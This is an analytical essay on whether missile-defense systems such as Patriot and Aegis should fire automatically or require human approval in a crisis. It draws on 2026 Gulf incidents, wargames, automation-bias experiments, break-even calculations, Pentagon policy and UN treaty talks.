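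Ukraine's defense ministry also claimed that Gulf countries fired 800 Patriots in the first three days, more than the 600 Ukraine had fired in four years. *$6m fireworks* (2026) reports that the ministry later admitted the numbers covered only some advanced types. Even if the figure of 800 is accurate, it does not prove waste, because firing two interceptors at each of the 339 missiles that CSIS recorded on 1 March would take 678.

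### Mistaken fire over Kuwait and damage in Bahrain

On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. CSIS blamed Kuwaiti air defenses for misidentifying the aircraft, and cited the loss as an example of how hard it is to follow events in a sky full of drones. Later reports blame a Kuwaiti fighter instead of a ground battery. Because CSIS was summarizing the first week of the war, the later account is probably better, and the case should not be counted as a Patriot accident.

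If a fighter pilot fired, a person made the mistake, and restricting Patriot's automatic mode would not have prevented it. Protecting the fighters would have required a rule that covered every Kuwaiti weapon, such as a requirement to check with American controllers before firing at an aircraft. That check would have delayed shots at real Iranian aircraft, but most of Iran's attacks came from drones and missiles, which look very different from fighters to a pilot close enough to see them. A pause after the first loss might also have saved the other two aircraft if the shots were far enough apart, but their timing is not public.

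Reports also linked a Patriot interceptor to civilian damage in Bahrain. The battery's mode is not public, so the incident is not evidence that automatic fire caused the damage. An interceptor that misses or breaks up can fall on a town whether a person or a computer launched it, and a successful interception also drops wreckage. Caine described debris from the Patriots themselves hitting the ground at Al Udeid. Human authorization would help only if the person refused some shots, such as those at a drone heading for empty ground. Limiting the envelope could do more, by forbidding automatic fire at low targets in directions where the interceptor would pass over houses. But a missile aimed at those houses would then need a person's approval, and there might be no time to give it.

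### Before the first attack

In the first week of March 2026, so many weapons were in the air that crews had good reason to treat a fast, unidentified track as hostile. On 27 February, the day before the war, Iran had fired nothing at the Gulf states. By the calculation used for Iraq in 2003, any shot a Patriot battery fired that day would have been a mistake. The shortage of interceptors was no reason to restrict automatic fire that day, since there were no drones to waste them on. The heavy attacks of March justify letting crews turn on the automatic mode quickly, but not keeping it on beforehand.

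The crew at Al Udeid had hours of warning and could prepare for one expected attack. A crisis that lasts weeks is harder, because crews have to stay ready while nearly every track is an airliner or a friendly aircraft. The months after the ceasefire were more like that, with long gaps between small attacks such as the two drones of 13 November. Neither the American nor the Gulf forces have published how Patriot crews set their systems between those attacks. That information would be much better evidence for a crisis rule than anything from March.

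## Experiments on people asked to approve fire

Armed forces rarely publish how commanders choose between automatic fire and human authorization, so researchers have studied the choice in experiments. In a Stanford University wargame, national security experts advised a president on whether to let a machine fire. In separate tests, people identified aircraft with advice that was sometimes wrong. The results give a rough idea of how often a person asked to approve a shot would catch the machine's mistake.

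### The Taiwan wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a game in which 214 players from government, the military, intelligence and universities formed 48 teams and played senior American officials in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Chinese warships and small maritime militia boats are crowding a US carrier strike group near the Taiwan Strait. Militiamen fire light weapons at a Navy helicopter, apparently without hitting it, and the American commander holds his fire. His crews are overworked and cannot keep up with the number of boats and aircraft.

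He asks for permission to use a new AI system that links the defenses of every ship in the group, ranks targets and tells friend from foe. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. The president asks the teams for advice and gives them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis with China.

Each team chose from seven orders. Three of them set who controls the system:

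| Order | Who picks the target | Who fires |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-fire | The system | The system |
| Manual firing control | The system | A person |
| Full human control | A person | A person |

The other four orders set when to shoot. One let the commander fire at nearby Chinese vessels with any weapon he thought fit. The others told him to hold fire unless fired upon, hold fire unless the president approved, or hold fire at all costs. Teams could combine orders, so a team that chose both auto-fire and "hold fire unless fired upon" would have been asking for an automatic mode with a condition attached, much like an Aegis doctrine statement.

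The briefing said full autonomy would raise combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent because the system could engage targets faster, but it did not define that term. This gain is much smaller than in the earlier worked example, where the automatic ship stopped twice as many of four missiles arriving together as the ship that waited for approval. The figure may be realistic for a standoff with small boats, but a team that turned down a 25 percent gain in this game might still want automatic fire against a saturation attack.

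Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied two facts in the teams' briefing. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and others read 95 to 99 percent. Some read that the crew had basic, mostly computer-based training, and others that the crew was well trained and the system had been tested in conditions as stressful as the crisis. Neither fact significantly changed the teams' choices.

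That is only weak evidence that such advisers don't care about accuracy or training. An even split would put 24 teams at each accuracy level. If 30 percent of teams told of low accuracy and 70 percent of those told of high accuracy really favored automatic fire, a comparison of that size would miss the difference about one time in five, and it would miss smaller differences much more often. In an earlier version of the paper, with 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues found a hint that accuracy mattered, but the larger sample did not confirm it. Wargames usually have even fewer runs. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a War on the Rocks article by wargame designers, calls small runs with uncontrolled variables the norm in their field.

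The teams may also have had a good reason to ignore the accuracy figures. The second part of the game describes hundreds of incidents in three days. Suppose the system judged 300 harmless encounters, each with its stated accuracy. It would mistake about 90 of them for threats at 70 percent accuracy, 15 at 95 percent and 3 at 99 percent. Even at 99 percent, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 95 percent. An adviser who worked this out would be wary of automatic fire at any accuracy in the briefing, though it is a guess that any team reasoned this way.

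The paper measures how far language models' choices differed from people's, but does not list how many of the 48 teams chose each order. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that play by language models is evidence about the models and not about people.

A later version of the game gives a better idea of what people choose. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a Vox article, Keating (2026) describes playing it in the fall of 2025 with political staffers and China specialists in Washington. They played advisers to President Xi Jinping, who was considering a similar system that had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. Every group required human authorization and kept that requirement as the crisis grew worse, though Keating does not say how many groups there were. His own team would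 have had to give the final order. If he means this literally, officials in Beijing would have made the decision, and no missile defense could wait that long.

### After the misfire

In the second move of the Stanford game, the president has turned on automatic fire regardless of what each team advised. After three days, an American destroyer opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. The teams then choose a response from options ranging from diplomacy and economic measures to invasion.

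Because this happens in every game, the results cannot show whether automatic fire makes a mistake more likely. They also cannot show whether China would react more angrily to a machine's mistake than to a mistaken shot ordered by an officer, since no team faced the latter. The 2025 version has the same limits. Keating's group insisted on human authorization, but the system fired on an American ship anyway because the script required it, so this should not count as evidence that authorization fails.

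The second move does show how experienced people respond after a mistake. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied China's reaction. In one version, Beijing claimed the seas around Taiwan as internal waters and moved to control flights to the island. In the other, it denounced the United States but called for calm, and its militia and coast guard boats withdrew. China's reaction significantly changed what the teams did. How far a misfire escalates may therefore depend a good deal on what the other side does next, which no restriction on the weapon can determine.

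Teams that made aggressive choices before the misfire made aggressive choices afterward 94 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for teams that had chosen restraint. But these figures show little about automatic fire, because Lamparth and colleagues counted all three control orders as aggressive, including full human control, as well as gathering intelligence after the misfire. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

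Other replays add little evidence. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes one that George Mason University ran in December 2023. The human players kept escalating with China, but there was only one human team.

Either of two small changes would make the game much more useful for writing crisis rules. Researchers could have some teams respond to a misfire in automatic mode and others to an identical shot that an officer had approved, or they could let each team's advice affect the chance of a misfire. The materials should be easy to get, because the Hoover Institution's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative keeps its games in an open archive for others to replicate and modify.

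### Spotting a machine's mistake

Participants in the wargame were asked whether they wanted human authorization. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested something closer to the approval itself. In 2022 they gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, with representative samples in seven of them and urban adults in China and Russia. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

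Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by its wing taper, wing tip shape and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, after they gave an answer, a supposed teammate recommended one, and they could then keep or change theirs. The teammate was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and participants read that it had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

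In the full sample, people changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Those who knew a little about AI were more likely to rely on it too much than those who knew a lot. To compare civilians with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues used only the 702 civilians who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

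| | Civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Right answer despite wrong advice (estimate) | 34% | 69% |

The third row is the paper's headline result. The fourth row is more useful for a rule about approving fire because it covers only the trials in which there was a mistake to catch. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI.

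The last row is an estimate from the others. An approver can let a machine's mistake through by giving up a right answer, which the study measured, or by making the same mistake independently, which the study did not count. There were only two possible answers, so cadets whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice. If cadets were right at first in 77 percent of the trials with wrong advice and then switched to the wrong answer in 8 percent, they ended up right in 69 percent. The 77 percent comes from practice rounds, which had no time limit, so the true figure may be lower. At 69 percent, the cadets would have caught about 10 of the 15 false threats that the wargame's system would report at 95 percent accuracy.

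The civilians did about as well in practice as they would have by guessing. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart and reads that the adviser has been extensively tested has good reason to follow it. Some of what the study counts as automation bias among civilians may therefore be a sensible response to their lack of skill.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, according to Kahn and colleagues. This probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the machine. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design should have produced about 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. A better estimate, again using the practice scores,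 is that cadets ended up wrong despite correct advice about 12 percent of the time, which in air defense would mean declining to shoot at a real attacker.

The samples also differ from a missile crew. Just under half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. They looked at pictures of one aircraft at a time, and mistakes had no consequences for them. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no alert.

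Participants probably also did better because they committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator at a console usually sees the computer's "hostile" symbol first. The results may therefore overstate how well a real approver would do.

### Training

West Point cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice, and the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for measured differences between the groups. They think military education and experience with AI explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets had also passed a demanding selection, were better at the task, and took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become familiar. Scores for AI knowledge and experience did not predict who followed bad advice, which is some evidence against the idea that teaching officers about AI made the difference.

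The last row of the table depends more directly on skill at the task itself. Civilians made so many errors of their own that, even if they had never changed a right answer, they would have caught only about half of the machine's mistakes.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, whether a person or an algorithm, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust. But the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so the cadets were relying on what the researchers had told them. That habit is good in an army that describes its systems accurately, but it leads people to approve mistakes when the army oversells them, as the US Army did to Patriot crews before 2003. Operators need to know the conditions in which their system goes wrong as well as its overall reliability.

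### Time and independent information

The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, about as long as the fastest responses the Carney's captain described in the Red Sea. That suggests a person can make a useful check in a few seconds if everything needed is on the screen and only one target needs attention. No trial presented several targets at once.

In the harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by looking, and Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of the analysis of mistakes. Yet an approver in a missile battery often has little more than the computer's label to go on. The journalist who played the wargame made the same point on a Lawfare podcast, asking what a human in the loop means if the person gets all their information from AI.

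Information from another source helps only if the approver uses it, which the Gettysburg's crew did not.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in the loop can create a false sense of security and sometimes makes accidents more likely. Kahn's example is a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's flight manual, pilots are to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely.

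This is a good argument against requiring approval for everything, but a catapult launch favors the computer. The computer has measured nearly everything that matters, and each launch goes much the same way. In a crisis, a missile defense system may lack the most important fact, such as which flight has just left the local airport, and a person may be able to find it out. Engaging a ballistic missile already identified by its speed and path is more like the catapult launch.

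### When approval is worth the delay

The experiments can be combined with the earlier worked example to estimate when authorization saves more lives than it costs. Let w be the share of the system's proposed shots that are aimed at harmless aircraft, c the chance that the approver stops such a shot, and d the increase in the chance that a real missile hits because approval takes time. Over many proposed shots, approval saves w × c × L_wrong lives per shot and costs (1 − w) × d × L_hit, where L_wrong and L_hit are the deaths from a mistaken shot and from a missile hit. Approval is worthwhile when

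w / (1 − w) > (d × L_hit) / (c × L_wrong).

The table uses the death tolls from Flight 655 (290) and the Stark (37). In the worked example, waiting 15 seconds for approval raised the chance that the missile would hit by about 8 percentage points at 300 meters per second and by 70 points at 850 meters per second. An approver with independent information catches 70 percent of mistakes, roughly the share the cadets caught. The 10 percent figure for an approver who has little beyond the machine's label is an assumption.

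| Harmless aircraft at risk | Incoming missile | Approver catches | Approval worthwhile if mistaken shots exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Slower | 70% | 1.5% of proposed shots |
| Airliner | Slower | 10% | 9% |
| Airliner | Faster | 70% | 11% |
| Airliner | Faster | 10% | 47% |
| Two-seat fighter | Slower | 70% | 68% |

Near a civil air route in a crisis, when most tracks are harmless, a ship's system could easily exceed the 1.5 percent threshold in the first row. Under steady attack by fast missiles, the same system probably would not reach 11 percent. Independent information lowers the threshold in the first row to about a sixth of that in the second, so giving the approver civil flight data can matter as much as the time allowed for approval. If the approver has nothing to check the label against, c is zero and approval only adds delay.

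The fighter row comes out against approval because it counts only the two people aboard and assumes a full 15-second delay.

These thresholds are too low if approvers also refuse shots they should allow. If they refused 12 percent of shots at real missiles, as the cadets' results imply, and never changed their minds, the threshold in the first row would rise from 1.5 to about 3.4 percent. Refusals would matter much less against the faster missile, because waiting 15 seconds for approval already lets it through.

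## Proposals and rules for limiting automatic fire

The thresholds above count only deaths from the shot itself or from the missile. In a crisis, when neither side has yet chosen war, the other side may also take a mistaken shot for a deliberate attack and respond with force, which could start a war. This risk is the main argument for limits that apply only in crises. In peacetime, crews rarely expect an attack, so they have little reason to use an automatic mode. In a war, waiting leads to the loss of ships and lives, and one more mistaken shot is less likely to change what the enemy does.

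### Whether a mistaken shot starts a war

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, for instance because a machine malfunctions. An automatic system firing on a misidentified airliner would be an example. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose without knowing that the act crosses the other side's red line. This would happen if the system fired, as its commander intended, at a patrol plane that the other side believed it was allowed to fly there.

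They find the record on accidents reassuring, because accidents have often raised tensions between countries but "have not led to escalation." The earlier cases fit this pattern. The attack on the Stark and the losses of Flights 655, 752 and 8243 all killed people from other countries, and none led to a war. Iran even accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq 15 days after losing Flight 655. Some historians think its leaders did so partly because they believed the Americans had fired deliberately.

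But few of these cases resemble the kind of crisis people worry about. Only Flight 655 involved two hostile forces that were already shooting at each other, and the country that lost the airliner was much weaker than its opponent. Even if all four cases counted equally, four accidents without a war are consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of war as high as 53 percent per accident. Showing that the chance is below 1 percent would take about 300 accidents without a war. Horowitz and colleagues also write that nuclear-armed states have spent vast resources on preventing unintended escalation. The absence of wars may therefore be partly a result of precautions like limits on automatic fire, which makes it a poor argument for dropping them.

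Supporters of limits can also reply that past accidents were slower and rarer than future ones will be. Speed matters most when both sides rely on automatic systems. Suppose two hostile warships are 20 km apart and one fires an interceptor at an aircraft between them. If the interceptor misses and flies on at 900 meters per second, it could reach the other ship in 22 seconds, and that ship's captain would have only that long to decide whether he was under attack. Horowitz and colleagues accept that automation could shorten the steps by which an incident escalates, but they think it could also give leaders more time by showing them more clearly what the other side is doing.

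The claim that accidents will become more common is harder to test. In 2003 Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. At that rate, a month-long crisis with 500 flights a day near the batteries would have about an even chance of at least one such shootdown. That rate is based on only two accidents, so the true chance could be anywhere from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. It would also depend on whether crews used wartime settings.

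The earlier break-even rule can include the risk of war. If a war would kill 10,000 people and a mistaken shot has a 1 percent chance of starting it, that risk adds 100 expected deaths to each mistaken shot. The table shows how sure a crew would then have to be that a track is hostile before firing, assuming a hit would kill 37 people, the number who died on the Stark.

| Risk of war | Track might be an airliner | Track might be a two-seat fighter |
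|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 1 percent after a mistaken shot | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 1 percent after a mistaken shot, and 1 percent more if the ship is hit | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The risk of war barely changes the answer for an airliner, because so many people are aboard, but it changes the answer completely for a fighter. Against the slower missile, with an approver who catches 70 percent of mistakes, human approval was worthwhile for fighters only if more than 68 percent of the system's proposed shots were mistaken. Including the 1 percent risk of war after a mistake lowers that threshold to about 4 percent, or to about 14 percent if a hit on the ship adds the same risk. The 1 percent is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. The risk of escalation matters mainly for military aircraft near a tense border or fleet, where counting only the people aboard would favor shooting.

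### The American directive

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not define "appropriate."

Officials often describe this as a requirement for a human in the loop, which Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls a myth. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he writes that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. The directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, which a commander can make by authorizing a mission or switching on a mode. His example is Phalanx, which an operator normally controls but switches to automatic when more threats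 arrive than the operator can handle. Horowitz considers the commander's authorization and the operator's decision to switch modes to be the required human judgment.

This account works if the person at the switch knows what the switch will do. The tactical director in Iraq who ordered launchers to ready did not know that his order would let the system fire. Horowitz adds that crews have used Phalanx safely for decades. That is mostly true, but in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target, and in 1991 an American frigate's Phalanx fired at a decoy cloud and hit the battleship USS Missouri.

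Some autonomous weapons need extra approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, but missile defenses usually do not. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases with personnel, or ships and vehicles with crews, against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". Horowitz's reason for the exemption is that such systems have existed for decades and ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the extra review for other weapons too.

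In an operator-supervised system, a person can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the worked example, a supervisor had only 10 to 20 seconds to do this, so in practice supervision protects better against a second mistaken shot than against the first.

The directive could still support a crisis rule, because it bars regional commanders from using an exempt system outside its exempt purpose without specific approval. Leaving Patriot's automatic mode on against all air traffic, with no attack under way, would arguably fall outside that purpose. But one could also argue that a system waiting for a saturation attack is serving its purpose, and the directive does not settle the question.

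The other support is the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, one that engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is such a group, but a general class of targets is not. By that definition, an officer who approves fire at the eight missiles now on the screen is probably still selecting the targets, while one who approves fire at anything that looks like a missile for the next 20 minutes has switched to autonomous fire. Both orders take 15 seconds, but the narrower one rules out firing at an airliner that appears a minute later.

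Designers must also give operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Meeting that requirement would address the failure of the standby order in 2003. These requirements do not cover which mode a captain should use during a crisis. Horowitz noted in May 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace the directive.

### The SIPRI and ICRC limits

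*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proposes three kinds of control over autonomous weapons. The controls are meant to reduce uncertainty, because a person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The first limits the weapon's types of target, area and duration of operation, and effects, and includes a means of shutting it down. The second limits the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. The third is human supervision, with the power to intervene.

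Some advocates of limits accept that people may be unable to control each shot at incoming missiles. Where supervision is weak, as on a ship facing many missiles, they want stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings to compensate. In a crisis near a civil air route, an attack may come too fast for supervision, and a government that will not close its airspace cannot clear the area of civil aircraft. That leaves limits on the weapon, chiefly on which types of target it may engage and how long it may operate automatically.

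A time limit on automatic fire does not delay a defense's response until the limit expires. Of the possible limits, it also makes automatic fire the easiest to end safely, because nobody has to remember to switch the mode off. However, the limit may expire between waves of an attack.

Boulanin and colleagues also warn against relying on approval alone. A weapon whose operator merely rubber-stamps the computer's choice is, they write, an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as one under remote control. They think several people should share supervision, each with a defined job. They cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely:

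people = vehicles + payloads + 1,

where the extra person is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload therefore needs three people. A missile battery is not a robot vehicle, so the formula fits only loosely, but in 2003 two people in a van ran a Patriot engagement. Neither had the sole job of doubting it.

These recommendations draw on a two-day workshop in 2019 where participants worked through fictional scenarios. They are reasoned judgments, and the workshop did not test whether crews who follow them make fewer mistakes.

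### The United Nations draft

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the treaty's expert group's draft as of 18 December 2025, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person has set the target parameters beforehand. On that wording, Patriot in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special both qualify, even though Aegis crews set targeting criteria in advance through doctrine statements.

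The draft also allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but names none. In Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Dutch chair of the talks describes the exclusion of existing defensive systems as one of the disputed points.

Navies and armies would lose little if the draft instrument covered their missile defenses. It does not ban such weapons, but calls on states to limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements a system can undertake by itself, and to make sure they can deactivate it in time. An Aegis crew can already set most of these limits. The draft also calls on states to counter automation bias. Its call to restrict use to military objectives is harder to meet, because the crew of a battery that fires at every unidentified track cannot be sure that all its targets are military.

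The newest idea for air defense is to limit the number of engagements. In the worked example, the ship might be allowed to fire at four targets automatically before needing a person's renewal. Against eight of the slower missiles, it would fire at the first four between 12 and 18 seconds after detection. If the 15-second decision on renewal starts with the first shot, the other four interceptors would leave between 27 and 33 seconds, while the missiles are still at least 15 km away. Without the cap, the last interceptor would leave at 26 seconds, so the cap delays it by only seven seconds. If the system is wrong, the cap limits the loss to four aircraft. A cap of one would limit the loss to a single aircraft, but a second missile at 850 meters per second would get through. No cap prevents the first mistaken engagement, which is the one most likely to start a war.

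Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), give a reason not to exempt air defenses. They argue that decades of automation have left some operators with only nominal control, and that by accepting this, governments have quietly set a low standard for other weapons. The Patriot's use in 2003 supports their argument, since automatic engagement was by then the Army's default against missiles and crews did not know how the computer identified targets. But the Army later added a control that requires operators to consent to each engagement, and Ukrainian crews often operate their systems manually. The Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns are also poor evidence that machines have displaced human judgment, because people overrode or misread the data.

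The draft has a more basic gap as a crisis rule because its provisions rest on the law of armed conflict, which mostly applies once fighting has begun. Before that, the more relevant treaty rule is an amendment to the Chicago Convention, in force since 1998, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It leaves each state to decide how its weapons are set.

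The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript (2026). Türkiye joined on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, a UN transcript shows. The ICRC (2026) wanted a stricter text and, in a working paper for that session, proposed banning systems that target people directly and restricting others to targets that are military by nature. Missiles, attack drones and warplanes would still qualify as targets under that rule, but an airliner would not, even if a crew suspected that someone was using it for an attack.

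The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Campaigners wanted it to open one-year negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The question of missile defenses will probably pass to these experts. Any result needs the consensus of all 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and Israel, which all operate missile defenses with automatic modes. For at least the next few years, limits for crises will have to come from national orders or agreements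 between rivals.

### What the other side can see

Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to show that they do not plan to attack and to keep accidents from escalating. Horowitz and Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), suggest several for military AI. Their main model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to meet regularly about incidents. They propose a similar agreement for autonomous systems, markings that let others recognize these systems, and agreed areas where neither side will send them.

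An agreement to limit automatic fire cannot easily cover the firing mode, because the mode is a console setting that outsiders cannot check. A Patriot radar looks much the same in any mode, and the crew can change the mode in seconds. An inspector in the van could confirm only the setting at that moment. Satellites could confirm steps such as removing missiles from launchers, but these take far longer to undo, so a government that wants its rival to be able to verify the limits must accept a slower return to full readiness.

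Pilots get a warning when a fire control radar locks on their aircraft, so the other side could see whether an agreement not to lock on outside self-defense was being kept. The agreement could also be reversed quickly, and it would have prevented an F-16 pilot from firing at a Patriot in 2003. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014, already discourages aiming fire control radars at ships and aircraft. The code is voluntary, and governments can still disagree about whether a violation occurred. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of locking its radar on a Japanese patrol plane, and the two U.S. allies disputed the facts for years. The rule also suits ships better than Patriot, which uses one radar to search and to track.

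Verification after a mistake may be more practical. If rivals agreed beforehand to share recordings like the Vincennes's tapes after any accidental shot, the side that fired could use them to support its claim that the shot was a mistake. Armed forces would resist this because the recordings reveal how their systems work, so a neutral expert panel could examine them and publish only its findings.

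A limit on automatic fire can prevent accidents even if the rival cannot see it, because a crew in semi-automatic mode is less likely to fire by mistake. Visibility matters for reassuring the rival and persuading it to adopt the same limit.

### The reward for striking first

Visibility also has a drawback, because an attacker who knows about a limit can plan around it. In the worked example, if four of the slower missiles arrive together and two hits put the ship out of action, the attacker succeeds about 35 percent of the time against automatic fire and every time if a person must approve each shot. The defender will probably switch to automatic fire after the first salvo, so the advantage goes to whoever fires first, and a limit should avoid creating that incentive in a crisis.

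The table compares the limits on this point and on the others that matter in a crisis.

| Limit | Seconds lost | Lifting it safely | Visible to the other side | Reward for striking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authorization for each shot | About 15 per shot | Crew must know the mode | No | Large if known |
| One approval for a raid | About 15, or none with early warning | Approval lapses by itself | No | Small, except with the fastest missiles |
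| Automatic fire only at missile-like tracks | None for those tracks | Crew must edit rules without error | No | Small |
| Cap on automatic engagements | None until the cap | One decision renews it | No | Small if the cap exceeds the likely raid |
| Agreed area without patrols | None | Needs notice to the other side | Yes | Small |
| No radar lock outside self-defense | A few | Immediate | Yes, to the pilot | Small |
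| Missiles removed from launchers | Many minutes | Slow | Yes | Large |

If one approval covers the whole raid, the ship still has time for four shots, which holds the attacker in this example to the same 35 percent as automatic fire. A commander who wants human authorization could therefore require one approval per raid, at least against slower missiles, without giving a rival much reason to fire first.

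### Commanders' objections

Many officers would reply that a captain has a duty to protect his crew and should not take a hit so that diplomats can avoid an incident. American rules of engagement in the Gulf in 1987 contained nearly the same principle. Montgomery's warning that human approval becomes more dangerous as missiles get faster supports this objection. The objection is strong against requiring approval for each shot, but weaker against a rule that still allows automatic fire at weapons that leave no time to decide.

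Officers also worry that an enemy will learn the rule. They can keep speed and height limits secret while publishing what pilots need to know, such as which areas to avoid and which radio frequencies to monitor. An enemy might still work out the limits by sending aircraft or drones toward the ship and watching how it responds.

Another objection is that changing the settings creates new ways to fail, as happened with the launchers on standby. This is a reason to make few changes and to make them the same way each time. A fleet could use one crisis setting, show it on every console and have crews practice switching out of it. A rule that changed with each day's intelligence would risk causing the confusion it was meant to prevent.

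Horowitz raises a broader concern about fighting without reliable communications. If operators need approval from a distant headquarters, jamming can prevent them from firing. A person at the console can still decide, so a crisis rule should normally give that person the authority to approve fire and specify what the crew should do if the link fails.

A captain could also object that people ordered most of the mistaken shots in the cases above, so a limit on automatic fire would have prevented few of them. But commanders often keep automatic modes off around friendly traffic already, and nobody can count the accidents this has prevented. The objection is still largely right, because a crisis rule that restricts only the computer leaves the crew free to make the same mistake by hand.

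### Automatic fire only at missile-like tracks

Hawley argues that people have time to deal with aircraft but often not with ballistic missiles. A possible compromise that answers many of these objections is to let the system fire by itself only at tracks that behave like missiles and require a person to order any other shot. It is difficult to define "missile-like" by something the radar measures. For example, a rule could combine the speed limit suggested for Patriot in the Gulf with limits from the sample doctrine statement, so that automatic fire covers any approaching track that is faster than 500 meters per second, or that is both below 500 feet and faster than 400 knots. The times below assume the same ship's radar, 15 meters above the sea.

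| Track | Speed and height | Time from detection to ship | Automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sea-skimming missile | 850 m/s at 5 meters | 29 seconds | Yes |
| Slower sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s at 5 meters | 83 seconds | Yes |
| Fighter flying low | 300 m/s at 300 feet | About 3 minutes | Yes |
| Cruise missile flying high | 250 m/s at 3,000 feet | About 9 minutes | No |
| Attack drone | 50 m/s at 100 feet | About 13 minutes | No |
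| Flight 655 | 385 knots, climbing to 12,950 feet | About 8 minutes | No |

Most tracks that need a person's order leave time for one. Radar can detect a high-flying missile from far away, so a 15-second approval uses little of the warning time. An attacker who flies higher to avoid automatic fire gives the crew minutes to decide, and so gains little by exploiting the rule. These are best cases, because a small drone may not appear on radar until it is close, and hills or jamming can hide any of these tracks for longer.

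The rule is too loose because it permits automatic fire at low-flying fighters. Lowering the height limit to 100 feet would exclude most of them, and a missile flying at 300 meters per second just above the new limit would still give more than two minutes' warning. But radars measure height poorly close to the sea, so a commander would need some margin, and a higher limit would expose more friendly aircraft to automatic fire.

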